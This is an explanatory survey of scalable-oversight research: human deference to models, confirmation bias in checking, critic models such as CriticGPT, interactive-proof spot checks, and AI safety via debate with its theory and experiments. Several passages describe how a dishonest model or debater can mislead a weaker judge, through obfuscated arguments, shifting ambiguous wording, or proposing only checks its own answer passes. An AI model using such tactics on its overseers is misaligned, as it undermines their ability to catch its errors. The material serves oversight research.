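A rough calculation suggests that participants could have reached 75% without catching a single mistake by the model. If people guess among four options whenever they don't know, an unaided score of 57.2% means that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they kept those answers and copied the model on the remaining 57% of questions, and it was right on 57.2% of those, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, almost exactly what the participants scored. The match may be a coincidence, because the model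 was probably less accurate on the questions that people found hard. Hard questions also lead to longer conversations, so the message counts don't prove that talking to the model was useless.

The QuALITY result is better evidence that participants checked what the model told them. They could not have known the answers in advance, they could look up the model's quotations, and the reanalysis found no link between longer conversations and wrong answers.

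*Confirmation bias* argues that researchers should compare any oversight method with simple deference, meaning that the person accepts whatever the model answers. On questions with two options,

person's accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × c

where a is the share of the model's answers that are right, r is the share of right answers that the person wrongly rejects, and c is the share of wrong answers that the person catches. Someone who defers rejects nothing and scores a. To do better, a person needs (1 − a) × c to be larger than a × r. If the model is right 75% of the time, the person must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the model is right 95% of the time, the person must be more than 19 times as likely. A method that helps people oversee a weak model can therefore make results worse with a strong one, even if people are just as good at telling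 right from wrong.

Deference can't count as oversight, however well it scores, because it means accepting every wrong answer. Accuracy also isn't always the right goal. If a wrong prescription could kill and a second opinion takes an hour, a patient may sensibly reject many right answers to catch one wrong one. But if a method scores below deference, its users should know how many right answers they reject for each error they catch.

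*Confirmation bias* cites a review of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. When the AI was better, adding a person typically lowered accuracy.

### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

*Confirmation bias* also reports two new experiments, which used two-option questions that few participants could answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that was right on three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, but always accepting the model's answer would have given them 75%.

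Half of these people also read arguments that the model had written for both options. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. They did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. In 72 conversations, people found the right answer even though the model had earlier picked the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from the model's responses, or both, so novices can sometimes find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

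In the main experiment, participants had more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, without using generative AI, they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer.

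People with the research questions got 73% right and people without them got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone got 75%. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. But if the research had worked as a check, their confidence in wrong answers should have fallen.

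*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for, or give more weight to, information that supports what one already believes. Many participants grew more confident because they had found nothing against the model's answer. One of them, who accepted a wrong answer about evidence law, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer".

Finding no objection is weak evidence that an answer is right when a novice would probably have missed one anyway. Suppose a novice finds no objection to 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. By the odds rule used earlier for polished answers, finding no objection should raise the odds that an answer is right only from 3 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1, or from 75% to 77%.

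The research questions did little to help, partly because the model that had made the mistakes also wrote the questions. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its research questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Even among the research questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. In the first of two waves of participants, people with the research questions did slightly but significantly worse than people without them. The researchers suggest that some participants worked through the list mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer.

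*Confirmation bias* tested simple methods on questions with two options, and it states that the results "say little" about scalable oversight in general. Multi-round debate, expert judges or tasks that are easier to check might lead to better results. The models were also old by 2026 standards. A newer one might have written better research questions, but it would probably also have made fewer mistakes, making deference harder to beat.

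### What to show the judge

An assistant can give a judge its verdict, its reasons or only the evidence it found. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared these on a fact-checking task, using the statements on which the AI model was least confident. On these statements, people without help were right 69.3% of the time and the model was right 60% of the time. People relied on the model too much when they saw its verdict with either its evidence and reasoning or its confidence. When they saw only the evidence it had found, they did no worse than people without help on the statements the model got wrong. Bare search results also did no harm, but they didn't help when the model was right, perhaps because people ignored them.

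Xu and colleagues found something similar in the experiment that included the split-up questions. On 122 questions where their model had low confidence, some participants saw its two most likely answers. When the model was right, these participants were much more accurate than unaided people, but when it was wrong, seeing its answers gave them no meaningful benefit. People who answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers didn't show this pattern. An assistant may therefore do less harm if it helps people look things up without giving its own conclusion, although people then lose some of the benefit when that conclusion is right.

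People who see an AI's recommendation can still judge more accurately than if they always followed it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing default judgments, which are court rulings against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers had to decide whether a case met each of several requirements. Without help, they were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement. With help, they caught most of its mistakes and were at least as accurate as the assistant alone on most requirements. Its bad recommendations led them to make some mistakes they would have avoided without it, but they gained more from the good ones.

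The type of task probably explains much of the contrast with the surgery and Lojban questions. A reviewer with a specific requirement to check can compare the recommendation with the case, while a novice with 20 minutes and a search engine may not recognize the page that answers a question about surgery.

### Critics that point to a flaw

A *critic* is a model that looks for flaws in another model's output and reports them to the judge. It can turn a vague question, such as whether a program is any good, into a specific one about a single line. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a critic to imitate people's written criticisms of short summaries. One summary in the paper described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

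People then looked for flaws in summaries of longer passages, and some people had eight of the critic's comments to consider. Those with the comments reported about 50% more flaws. To check that they weren't just accepting whatever the critic wrote, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Judges found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critic's help. About the same share of reported flaws were valid with help (71%) as without it (73%).

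Most of the extra flaws were minor, and judges with a critic still missed the planted flaw more than half the time. The judges could also understand the passages themselves, so the critic mainly made up for their limited attention. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model can recognize a bad summary without being able to explain what is wrong with it, and larger models were not clearly better at explaining the flaws they recognized. A judge who relied on such a critic would not learn of some of the flaws it had detected.

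McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied a harder and more realistic task, reviewing computer code written by ChatGPT. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF, which could have taught it to write criticism that merely sounds good. To guard against this, contractors first hid bugs in the code and recorded them. When the contractors rated the critic's comments, they could check whether it had found a known bug. A critic trained without the hidden bugs did much worse.

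CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than the contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. One program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", but it only checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could create a folder with a similar name to get past this check.

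CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more of these false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticized

A larger k favors longer critiques. They did not know which setting would be best for training a model.

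The best setting for an AI critic depends on who reads its critiques. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 programs have a serious bug. A sensitive setting flags 8 of them along with 18 sound programs, so 31% of its alarms are real. A less sensitive setting flags 6 of them and 4 sound programs, so 60% are real. A programmer who can test each complaint may prefer the sensitive setting, since a false alarm only wastes time. With that setting, a novice who can't test the complaints would have to reject 18 sound programs to stop 8 buggy ones, or start ignoring the alarms.

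Experienced contractors filtered out some of the false alarms. When they started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and occasionally added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. However, the programs were short, and the experiment didn't test whether training on these better reviews produces a better model.

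The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than the rating implied. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of the supposedly flawless answers that poorly. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a bad critique.

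A critic can also be right that an answer is wrong but blame the wrong step. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides test sets for this in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Experts marked where the reasoning in each flawed solution goes wrong or explained the error. One part of the coding set contains arguments with the correct verdict on a program but faulty reasons, so a test that scored only the verdict would accept them. This matters for oversight because a critic that is right for bad reasons may fail on harder problems. The researchers tested critics up to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, and found that performance varied.

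### What can a user's own checks guarantee?

If neither a critic nor a search finds a flaw, the judge still has to decide whether to accept the work. In computer science, an *interactive proof* lets a weak checker test a far more powerful prover's claim by asking questions whose answers the checker can verify. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this method to a fallible person questioning a language model.

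One classic check concerns matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose an AI system claims that matrix C is the product of A and B. The user picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies B by the list and then A by the result, and compares this with C times the list. If C is wrong, the two sides will still match at most half the time. Each check takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and the user can repeat it with new random lists. A wrong C passes five independent checks with a probability of at most

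0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

People also make arithmetic mistakes. If q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the lowest chance that the user performs the check correctly, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

1 − c × (1 − q)

This assumes the worst, that a false claim passes every check that the user gets wrong. For true claims, the worst case is that any mistake leads the user to reject the claim. If the AI system always supplies what the user needs, five checks with q = 0.5 give these limits:

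| Chance that the user does a check correctly | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1% | 100% |
| 99% | 3.3% | 95% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 59% |
| 80% | 7.8% | 33% |

Human error is a bigger problem for true claims than for false ones, because a true claim has to pass every check. A user who keeps adding checks will eventually reject nearly every claim. Several small checks can still be more reliable than one big one. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a person who runs five random checks on a matrix product accepts a wrong one at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a person who multiplies the matrices directly. Both figures depend on untested assumptions about how reliable people are.

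Few tasks have a check as powerful as the one for matrices. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as never putting one speaker in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a randomly chosen check misses the problem 99% of the time. If the user does 90% of checks correctly, the schedule would have to pass more than 300 random checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad one down to 5%, so going through the whole list twice would be quicker.

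The 3% figure is also wrong if the checks share a weakness. Suppose one model proposes all five checks for its own answer, and 30% of its false claims rest on a misunderstanding that also shapes the checks, so no check can expose the error. For the other false claims, each check misses the error 29% of the time. Each check then misses about half of all false claims, just as before, but all five together miss about 30%, ten times the figure from simple multiplication. The miss rate could be even higher if the model proposed only checks that its answer would pass, in order to get the answer accepted.

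The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove requires a known limit on how often each new check passes a false claim, whatever has happened in the conversation so far. The checks don't have to be independent. In the schedule example, the user gets this limit by listing all the requirements before the conversation starts and drawing from the list at random, so the AI system can't steer the choice. The user can also follow up on anything suspicious, as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random. A patient asking about a diagnosis has no such list, and neither does the official with the tram report.

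Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a weaker model questioned a stronger one without any such guarantee. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers without a change and 15% of its wrong ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval no longer indicated that an answer was right.

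## How is debate supposed to help a weaker judge?

The official with the tram report needs some way to choose what to check. In a *debate*, a second AI system makes that choice by arguing against the system that gave the answer. Training rewards it for persuading a weaker judge, so it should learn to find the weakest point in the other side's case and show it to the judge.

### The rules of the game

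Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with these steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The instruction might be to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
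5. Whatever the winner gains, the loser loses, which makes the game *zero-sum*.

Debaters who could both do well in the same debate might each benefit from leaving the other's mistakes unchallenged. Zero-sum rewards remove that incentive. Developers can save human time by using a reward model to judge most debates. After training, they can skip the debate and use only the opening answers.

In one of the paper's examples, two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali is warmer, so the judge may prefer it. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full list of arguments for and against each place, because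 the debaters follow a single line of argument. A debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent's other points still look strong.

Debate takes less work than splitting up a question because the official would follow only one branch from top to bottom. That means understanding four narrowing steps and judging one small question about the tram line's risks, instead of hundreds.

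### What a novice can tell from a game of Go

Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't rate a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person. But a second copy of AlphaZero can respond with its best countermove, and the two copies can play on to the end of the game, when the novice can count the score. The full case for the original move is the tree of all possible continuations, which is far too large for anyone to read. One game between two strong players is evidence about the whole tree, though much weaker evidence if the loser blundered halfway through.

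Complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems need, has an exact version of this idea. In that version, the human judge is replaced by a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The questions the judge can settle then depend on how much the debaters may say.

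| What the judge does | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | Those with a quick method of solution | P |
| Checks an answer that one AI system supplies | Those with answers that are quick to check, such as a sudoku | NP |
| Hears one claim and one reply | Those where some claim survives every possible reply | Σ₂P |
| Judges a debate that may grow longer as questions get larger | Those that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

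Judging answers directly, as raters do in RLHF, corresponds to NP. A debate about a question q corresponds to a formula of the form

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that … the judge accepts (q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

where Alice picks x₁ and x₃ and Bob picks x₂. Alice can win exactly when the formula is true. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form, including the question of which side wins a Go game with a limited number of turns under perfect play. PSPACE contains all of NP, and complexity theorists generally believe that it is much larger.

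Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. Real models have limited computing power, and people make mistakes that the program in the theorem doesn't. Still, the theorem shows that debate with a weak judge need not be limited to questions whose answers the judge could check directly.

### From 1,024 numbers to one

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a debate can narrow a dispute, and a simple sum shows it just as well. Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 51,207, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge can look up any number in the list but has no time to add them all.

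Alice has to give a sum for each half of the list, say 25,610 and 25,597. The judge checks that these add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob disputes the second. Alice splits that half in two and gives sums of 12,801 and 12,796, and Bob picks again. The disputed range shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 512, then 256, and after ten steps to a single number. Alice is now claiming, for instance, that the 700th number is 58. The judge looks it up and finds 51, so Bob wins.

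If Alice's total had been right, she could have given correct sums at every step, and any number Bob chose would have matched the list. So her best strategy is to start with the true total. The judge does ten additions and one lookup instead of 1,023 additions. Doubling the list adds only one step, so a million numbers take 20 steps and a billion take 30.

A verdict against Alice doesn't prove that Bob's total is right. Training over many debates is supposed to teach debaters to open with correct totals, because a debater that opens with a wrong one will lose to any opponent that adds the numbers correctly.

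Comparing Irving and colleagues' judge with Goldman's novice, which they don't do themselves, helps to show what debate adds. For this judge the total is *esoteric*, Goldman's word for a statement that a novice can't test, while the value of the 700th number is *exoteric*, because anyone can look it up. Viewers of the German talk show about diesel fumes couldn't make the two experts narrow their dispute to something a viewer could look up, so they had to judge by performance, and Köhler performed better. Developers can mostly avoid such a difference in skill by having a model debate a copy of itself. Even between equally skilled debaters, though, the true side may be harder to argue.

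### A test with handwritten digits

Language models were too weak for real debates in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. They trained it on randomly chosen pixels. Then two debaters, which could see the whole image, took turns revealing one pixel each. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

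| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins if the liar may switch digits | Honest wins if the liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column reports a demanding test, in which the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if the lie succeeded in any game. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, suggests this result arises because an image usually contains more convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. In one game, the liar revealed the curve at the bottom of a 5 to make it look like a 6. The honest debater revealed pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

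The test left out much of what makes real arguments hard to judge. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake one, whereas a debater using words can make things up. A search program with full access to the judge chose the moves for both sides, so they played much closer to perfectly than we could expect in an argument about a tram line.

### What has to be true for debate to work

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Some informal evidence for this came from a game in which two people argued about a photo the judge couldn't see. Suppose the photo shows a cat, and Alice says a small rectangle contains its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs a new lie for every such detail.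 Each player could reveal one pixel to the judge to settle a dispute, and the honest player usually won.

But some lies are easy to tell and hard to refute. Köhler's remark about smokers took one sentence, while a proper answer would have taken many. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) find it especially doubtful that one of the two debaters will be truthful, since that depends on whether the truth is easier to defend on the question being debated.

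The debaters must also play nearly as well as possible. Programs such as AlphaZero became very strong by playing against themselves, but Irving and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees self-play will produce such strong debaters. They describe a cycle that could prevent it. Both debaters learn to be honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One then starts lying again and wins for a while.

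Finally, the judge has to answer the small question at the end correctly. This is easy when the question is the value of a number in a list. In another example from the 2018 paper, the debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long, and the judge eventually has to decide whether one statement follows from three others that contain unfamiliar technical words. Someone with basic mathematical training might be able to do that from the form of the statements alone, but the paper concedes that readers will feel uneasy about it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical tactics sway human judges on questions where the experimenters know the correct answer.

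### When does the truth win?

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simplified debate mathematically. In their model, a long list of facts describes the world. Each debater may reveal N of these facts and can't lie about them. The judge draws perfect conclusions from what they reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief scores higher.

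If the question depends on at most N facts, the debate ends with the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all of them. If it depends on even one more, the debate can end with an answer that is as wrong as possible.

Suppose the question is whether a tram design meets all of 40 safety requirements, and it does. The honest debater has to show this for each one, while the liar only has to talk about something else. If each debater has 20 turns and the honest one proves one requirement per turn, 20 remain unproven. A judge who gives each of these an independent 50% chance of holding will put the chance that they all hold at 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million, so the liar wins easily without saying anything false.

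On other questions, the judge stays undecided or keeps changing sides until the last relevant fact comes out. A dishonest debater can also raise a problem that looks serious and takes several turns to rebut, then keep raising others like it until the judge runs out of patience.

Debate works better when arguments are independent pieces of evidence. By the odds rule used earlier for experts, each argument then multiplies the odds by its own factor. Both debaters should use their strongest arguments, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. Any error comes from leaving out the weaker arguments they had no time to make. If they start with the strongest, the judge can stop as soon as the losing side's remaining arguments can't change the result.

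Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if the result depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. This can be checked without an answer key. The digit experiment is consistent with their suggestion. With four pixels and a liar that could switch digits, the honest debater won 68% of games when it moved second and 51% when it moved first. When the liar had to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won 87% and 84%.

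Kovařík and Carey's model leaves out the kind of claim that made the sum easy to judge. A debater can reveal single numbers but can't say that the first 512 add up to 25,610. Since the total depends on all 1,024 numbers, each debater would need 1,024 turns to be sure of proving it, instead of ten. Such broad claims commit a debater to something the opponent can later disprove, and Kovařík and Carey themselves expect them to be critical to debate's success.

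### Mistakes that neither debater can find

In late 2019, researchers at OpenAI tried debate with people in every role. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about short but confusing physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, even smart, motivated judges who spent around an hour weren't reliable. The dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions, pretend to misunderstand them or change the subject.

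The researchers therefore made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before, and the last round decided the winner. The dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording, later claiming whichever meaning suited them best. In response, the researchers added *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen what was said since, so it can't adjust its explanation to fit. Developers can easily do this with a language model by removing the later messages from its input. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends the problems debate can settle beyond PSPACE to a class called NEXP.

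In the sum example, Bob could always tell which half was wrong because he could add. But Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which Bob knows something is wrong but can't tell where. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

To build an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were correct, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater asserts the claim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. Some of the claims will be false, and together they can support almost anything. But the dishonest debater doesn't know which ones are false either, so even cross-examination can't reveal them.

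Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. Quick tests can show that such a number has smaller factors without revealing what they are. Alice claims that it has none, because there is no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one half of this argument is false, but to say which, he would have to know roughly where the factors are, and nobody had found them when Barnes and Christiano wrote. They think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, since finding factors is famously hard. But for every physics question they were studying, they could construct dishonest arguments that looked much like honest ones.

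Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither debater knows which. As with the conference schedule that broke one of its 100 requirements, checking one step at random finds the mistake only 1% of the time. The judge needs to check 90 different steps for a 90% chance of finding it. If the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one wrong step, checking a step and finding it correct raises the probability that the argument is sound only from 50% to about 50.3%.

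The judge can't simply side with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. In the physics debates, some honest arguments had around 30 claims when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to reach the right verdict. Experts often know an answer from experience and find it hard to explain it in small steps that a layperson can follow. They may then be unable to find a mistake in a long, fragile argument, even in their own field.

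Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find its flaws. The argument must therefore be fairly short, or robust enough that a few mistakes couldn't overturn it. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### Writing out the whole argument

In the original theory, an honest debater might need unlimited computing power to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names one step that he disputes, and the judge checks only that step.

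This prevents obfuscation because Bob can check the written steps one by one. If the conclusion is wrong, one of the steps must be wrong, and checking them takes him about as long as Alice took to write them. In the RSA-2048 example, Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which no computer could finish.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider tasks such as drafting a legal contract, where every passage matters and only a person can judge whether it is right. Having people read each contract in full would make training far too expensive. With their method, the number of sentences a person has to read stays the same however long the contract is.

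The result has demanding conditions. There must be a complete argument that people could check given enough time, and the AI system must be able to write it. The debaters must also predict very accurately how people would judge each step.

People don't always agree, so in another version of the method, a debater estimates the share of raters who would give a certain answer. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study she considers flawed and estimates that three quarters of raters would agree with her. If Bob disputes the estimate, the developers ask a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

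Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument. The proof therefore assumes that if each estimate is off by at most δ, the chance of reaching a given conclusion changes by at most K × δ. The number of ratings needed grows with K², so the method saves little when K is large, which may happen when every step matters.

A constant number of ratings can still be large. With K = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A more careful analysis could presumably reduce this greatly, but the theorem guarantees only that the number doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

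### Betting on the weak step

Many arguments are too long to write out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the game so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, states how likely each of them is to be true. Alice then picks one, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and defends it in the next round by splitting it again. A person judges only the last claim. If Alice says that Bob's final estimate is too low, her reward for that round is

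judge's verdict (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false) − Bob's estimate

and Bob loses the same amount. If she says that it is too high, the sign flips. Alice also earns more at the start if Bob considers her answer likely.

In a simplified, one-round version of the 100-step argument, Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be right. If Alice bets that this is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so she averages zero. She can do better only if she knows more than Bob about where the mistake is. Her answer depends on all the steps being right, so Bob can also rate it as very unlikely, and the obfuscated argument then earns her almost nothing.

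But a dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a sound argument. Suppose all 100 steps are right, and Bob says that exactly one is wrong and is equally likely to be any of them. He has completely denied Alice's conclusion, but his estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point, so she gains just 0.01 by correcting him.

Suppose instead that two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and Alice claims that most did. To overturn this claim, Bob has to say that a quarter of the favorable studies are flawed. He therefore gives each favorable study a 75% chance of being sound, and Alice gains 0.25 by picking a sound one.

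Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if doubts of size ε about each part have at most a ρ × ε probability of changing the conclusion. ρ is 4 for the drug studies and 100 for an argument that needs all of its 100 steps.

They prove two things about this game. If Alice is honest, has a sufficiently stable argument and knows the right answer to every part of it, she is guaranteed a minimum reward against any Bob, however powerful. If she is dishonest, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep her average reward low, whether or not her argument is stable. An unstable argument can therefore cause the method to reject a correct answer, but doesn't help a wrong one win. If training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, Alice will answer almost every question correctly.

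The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method of constructing him requires knowing the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him. The bound on his computing power also grows about eightfold with each additional part that Alice splits a claim into, so she can use only a few parts per round. And the guarantee is an average over many questions, so the verdict in a particular debate can still be wrong.

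Stability also affects how many debates training requires. Developers need roughly ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of rounds, before they can learn much from the results about whether Alice is honest. For five rounds, that is about 32 debates if ρ is 2 but 100,000 if ρ is 10. The method suits mathematical proofs badly because a proof often fails if a single step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs in Lean and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

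An earlier version of the theorem used an incorrect definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

### How much does the judge have to read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of a debate a judge could read and still reach the right verdict. They measured this in bits, the zeros and ones of computer data, and described a computation as a network of gates that each combine two bits into one.

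Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. With s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) bits to learn which gate Bob means. Three more bits give Alice's output for that gate and its two inputs, so the total is

log₂(s) + 3

This comes to 13 bits for 1,024 gates, 23 for a million, and only 43 for a trillion. For every problem that debate can solve efficiently, there is a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read at least about 20 bits, and the paper gives roughly that number as the amount needed in practice. More complicated computations need somewhat more.

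The judge uses most of those bits only to find where to look, and then judges a single gate. A person would read sentences rather than bits and would need some context to understand them. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models can approach this efficiency.

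For some questions, the judge may not need a second debater. Chen and colleagues prove this for computations whose results stay the same even if a small share of the human judgments in them are wrong. The basic idea is to spot-check those judgments. If changing the result takes errors in more than 5% of the judgments, 60 random checks would expose a false result about 95% of the time. The full method also needs steps to stop the AI system from misreporting which judgments the computation used.

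Spot checks don't work when a single wrong judgment can change the result. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method with only one AI system can efficiently verify every computation of this kind. A second debater is most useful for such arguments, provided it can find the mistake.

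## Does watching a debate make a weaker judge more accurate?

Experimenters test whether debate works with imperfect debaters and judges by using questions with known answers and counting how often the judge picks the right side. They also need a comparison, because a judge who is right 80% of the time after a debate might have done just as well alone or after listening to one adviser.

### One adviser instead of two

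Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system or person argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant this to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model argues well for whatever it says and raters can't tell when it is wrong.

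An ordinary assistant defends a wrong answer less than half the time, which greatly affects the result. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human consultants, judges were right 74% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the consultant was lying, so they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If the consultants had been honest on 90% of the questions, the same judges would have scored 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 85%, slightly more than the 84% they scored after debates.

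So consultancy with assigned answers is a weak baseline for debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also point this out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. But the 85% figure doesn't show how often judges accept wrong answers, which matters for oversight. Those judges would still accept 40% of the consultant's wrong answers, whereas they sided with the wrong answer in only 16% of debates. In 2024 Fabien Roger proposed a fairer comparison called *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it thinks is right.

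### Debates about short stories

Most of the early experiments used questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset. The first results were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers produced one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, each with a few quotations from the story. Judges hired online could look at the whole story for only 90 seconds. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments did not clearly help, and a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they had mistrusted the arguments.

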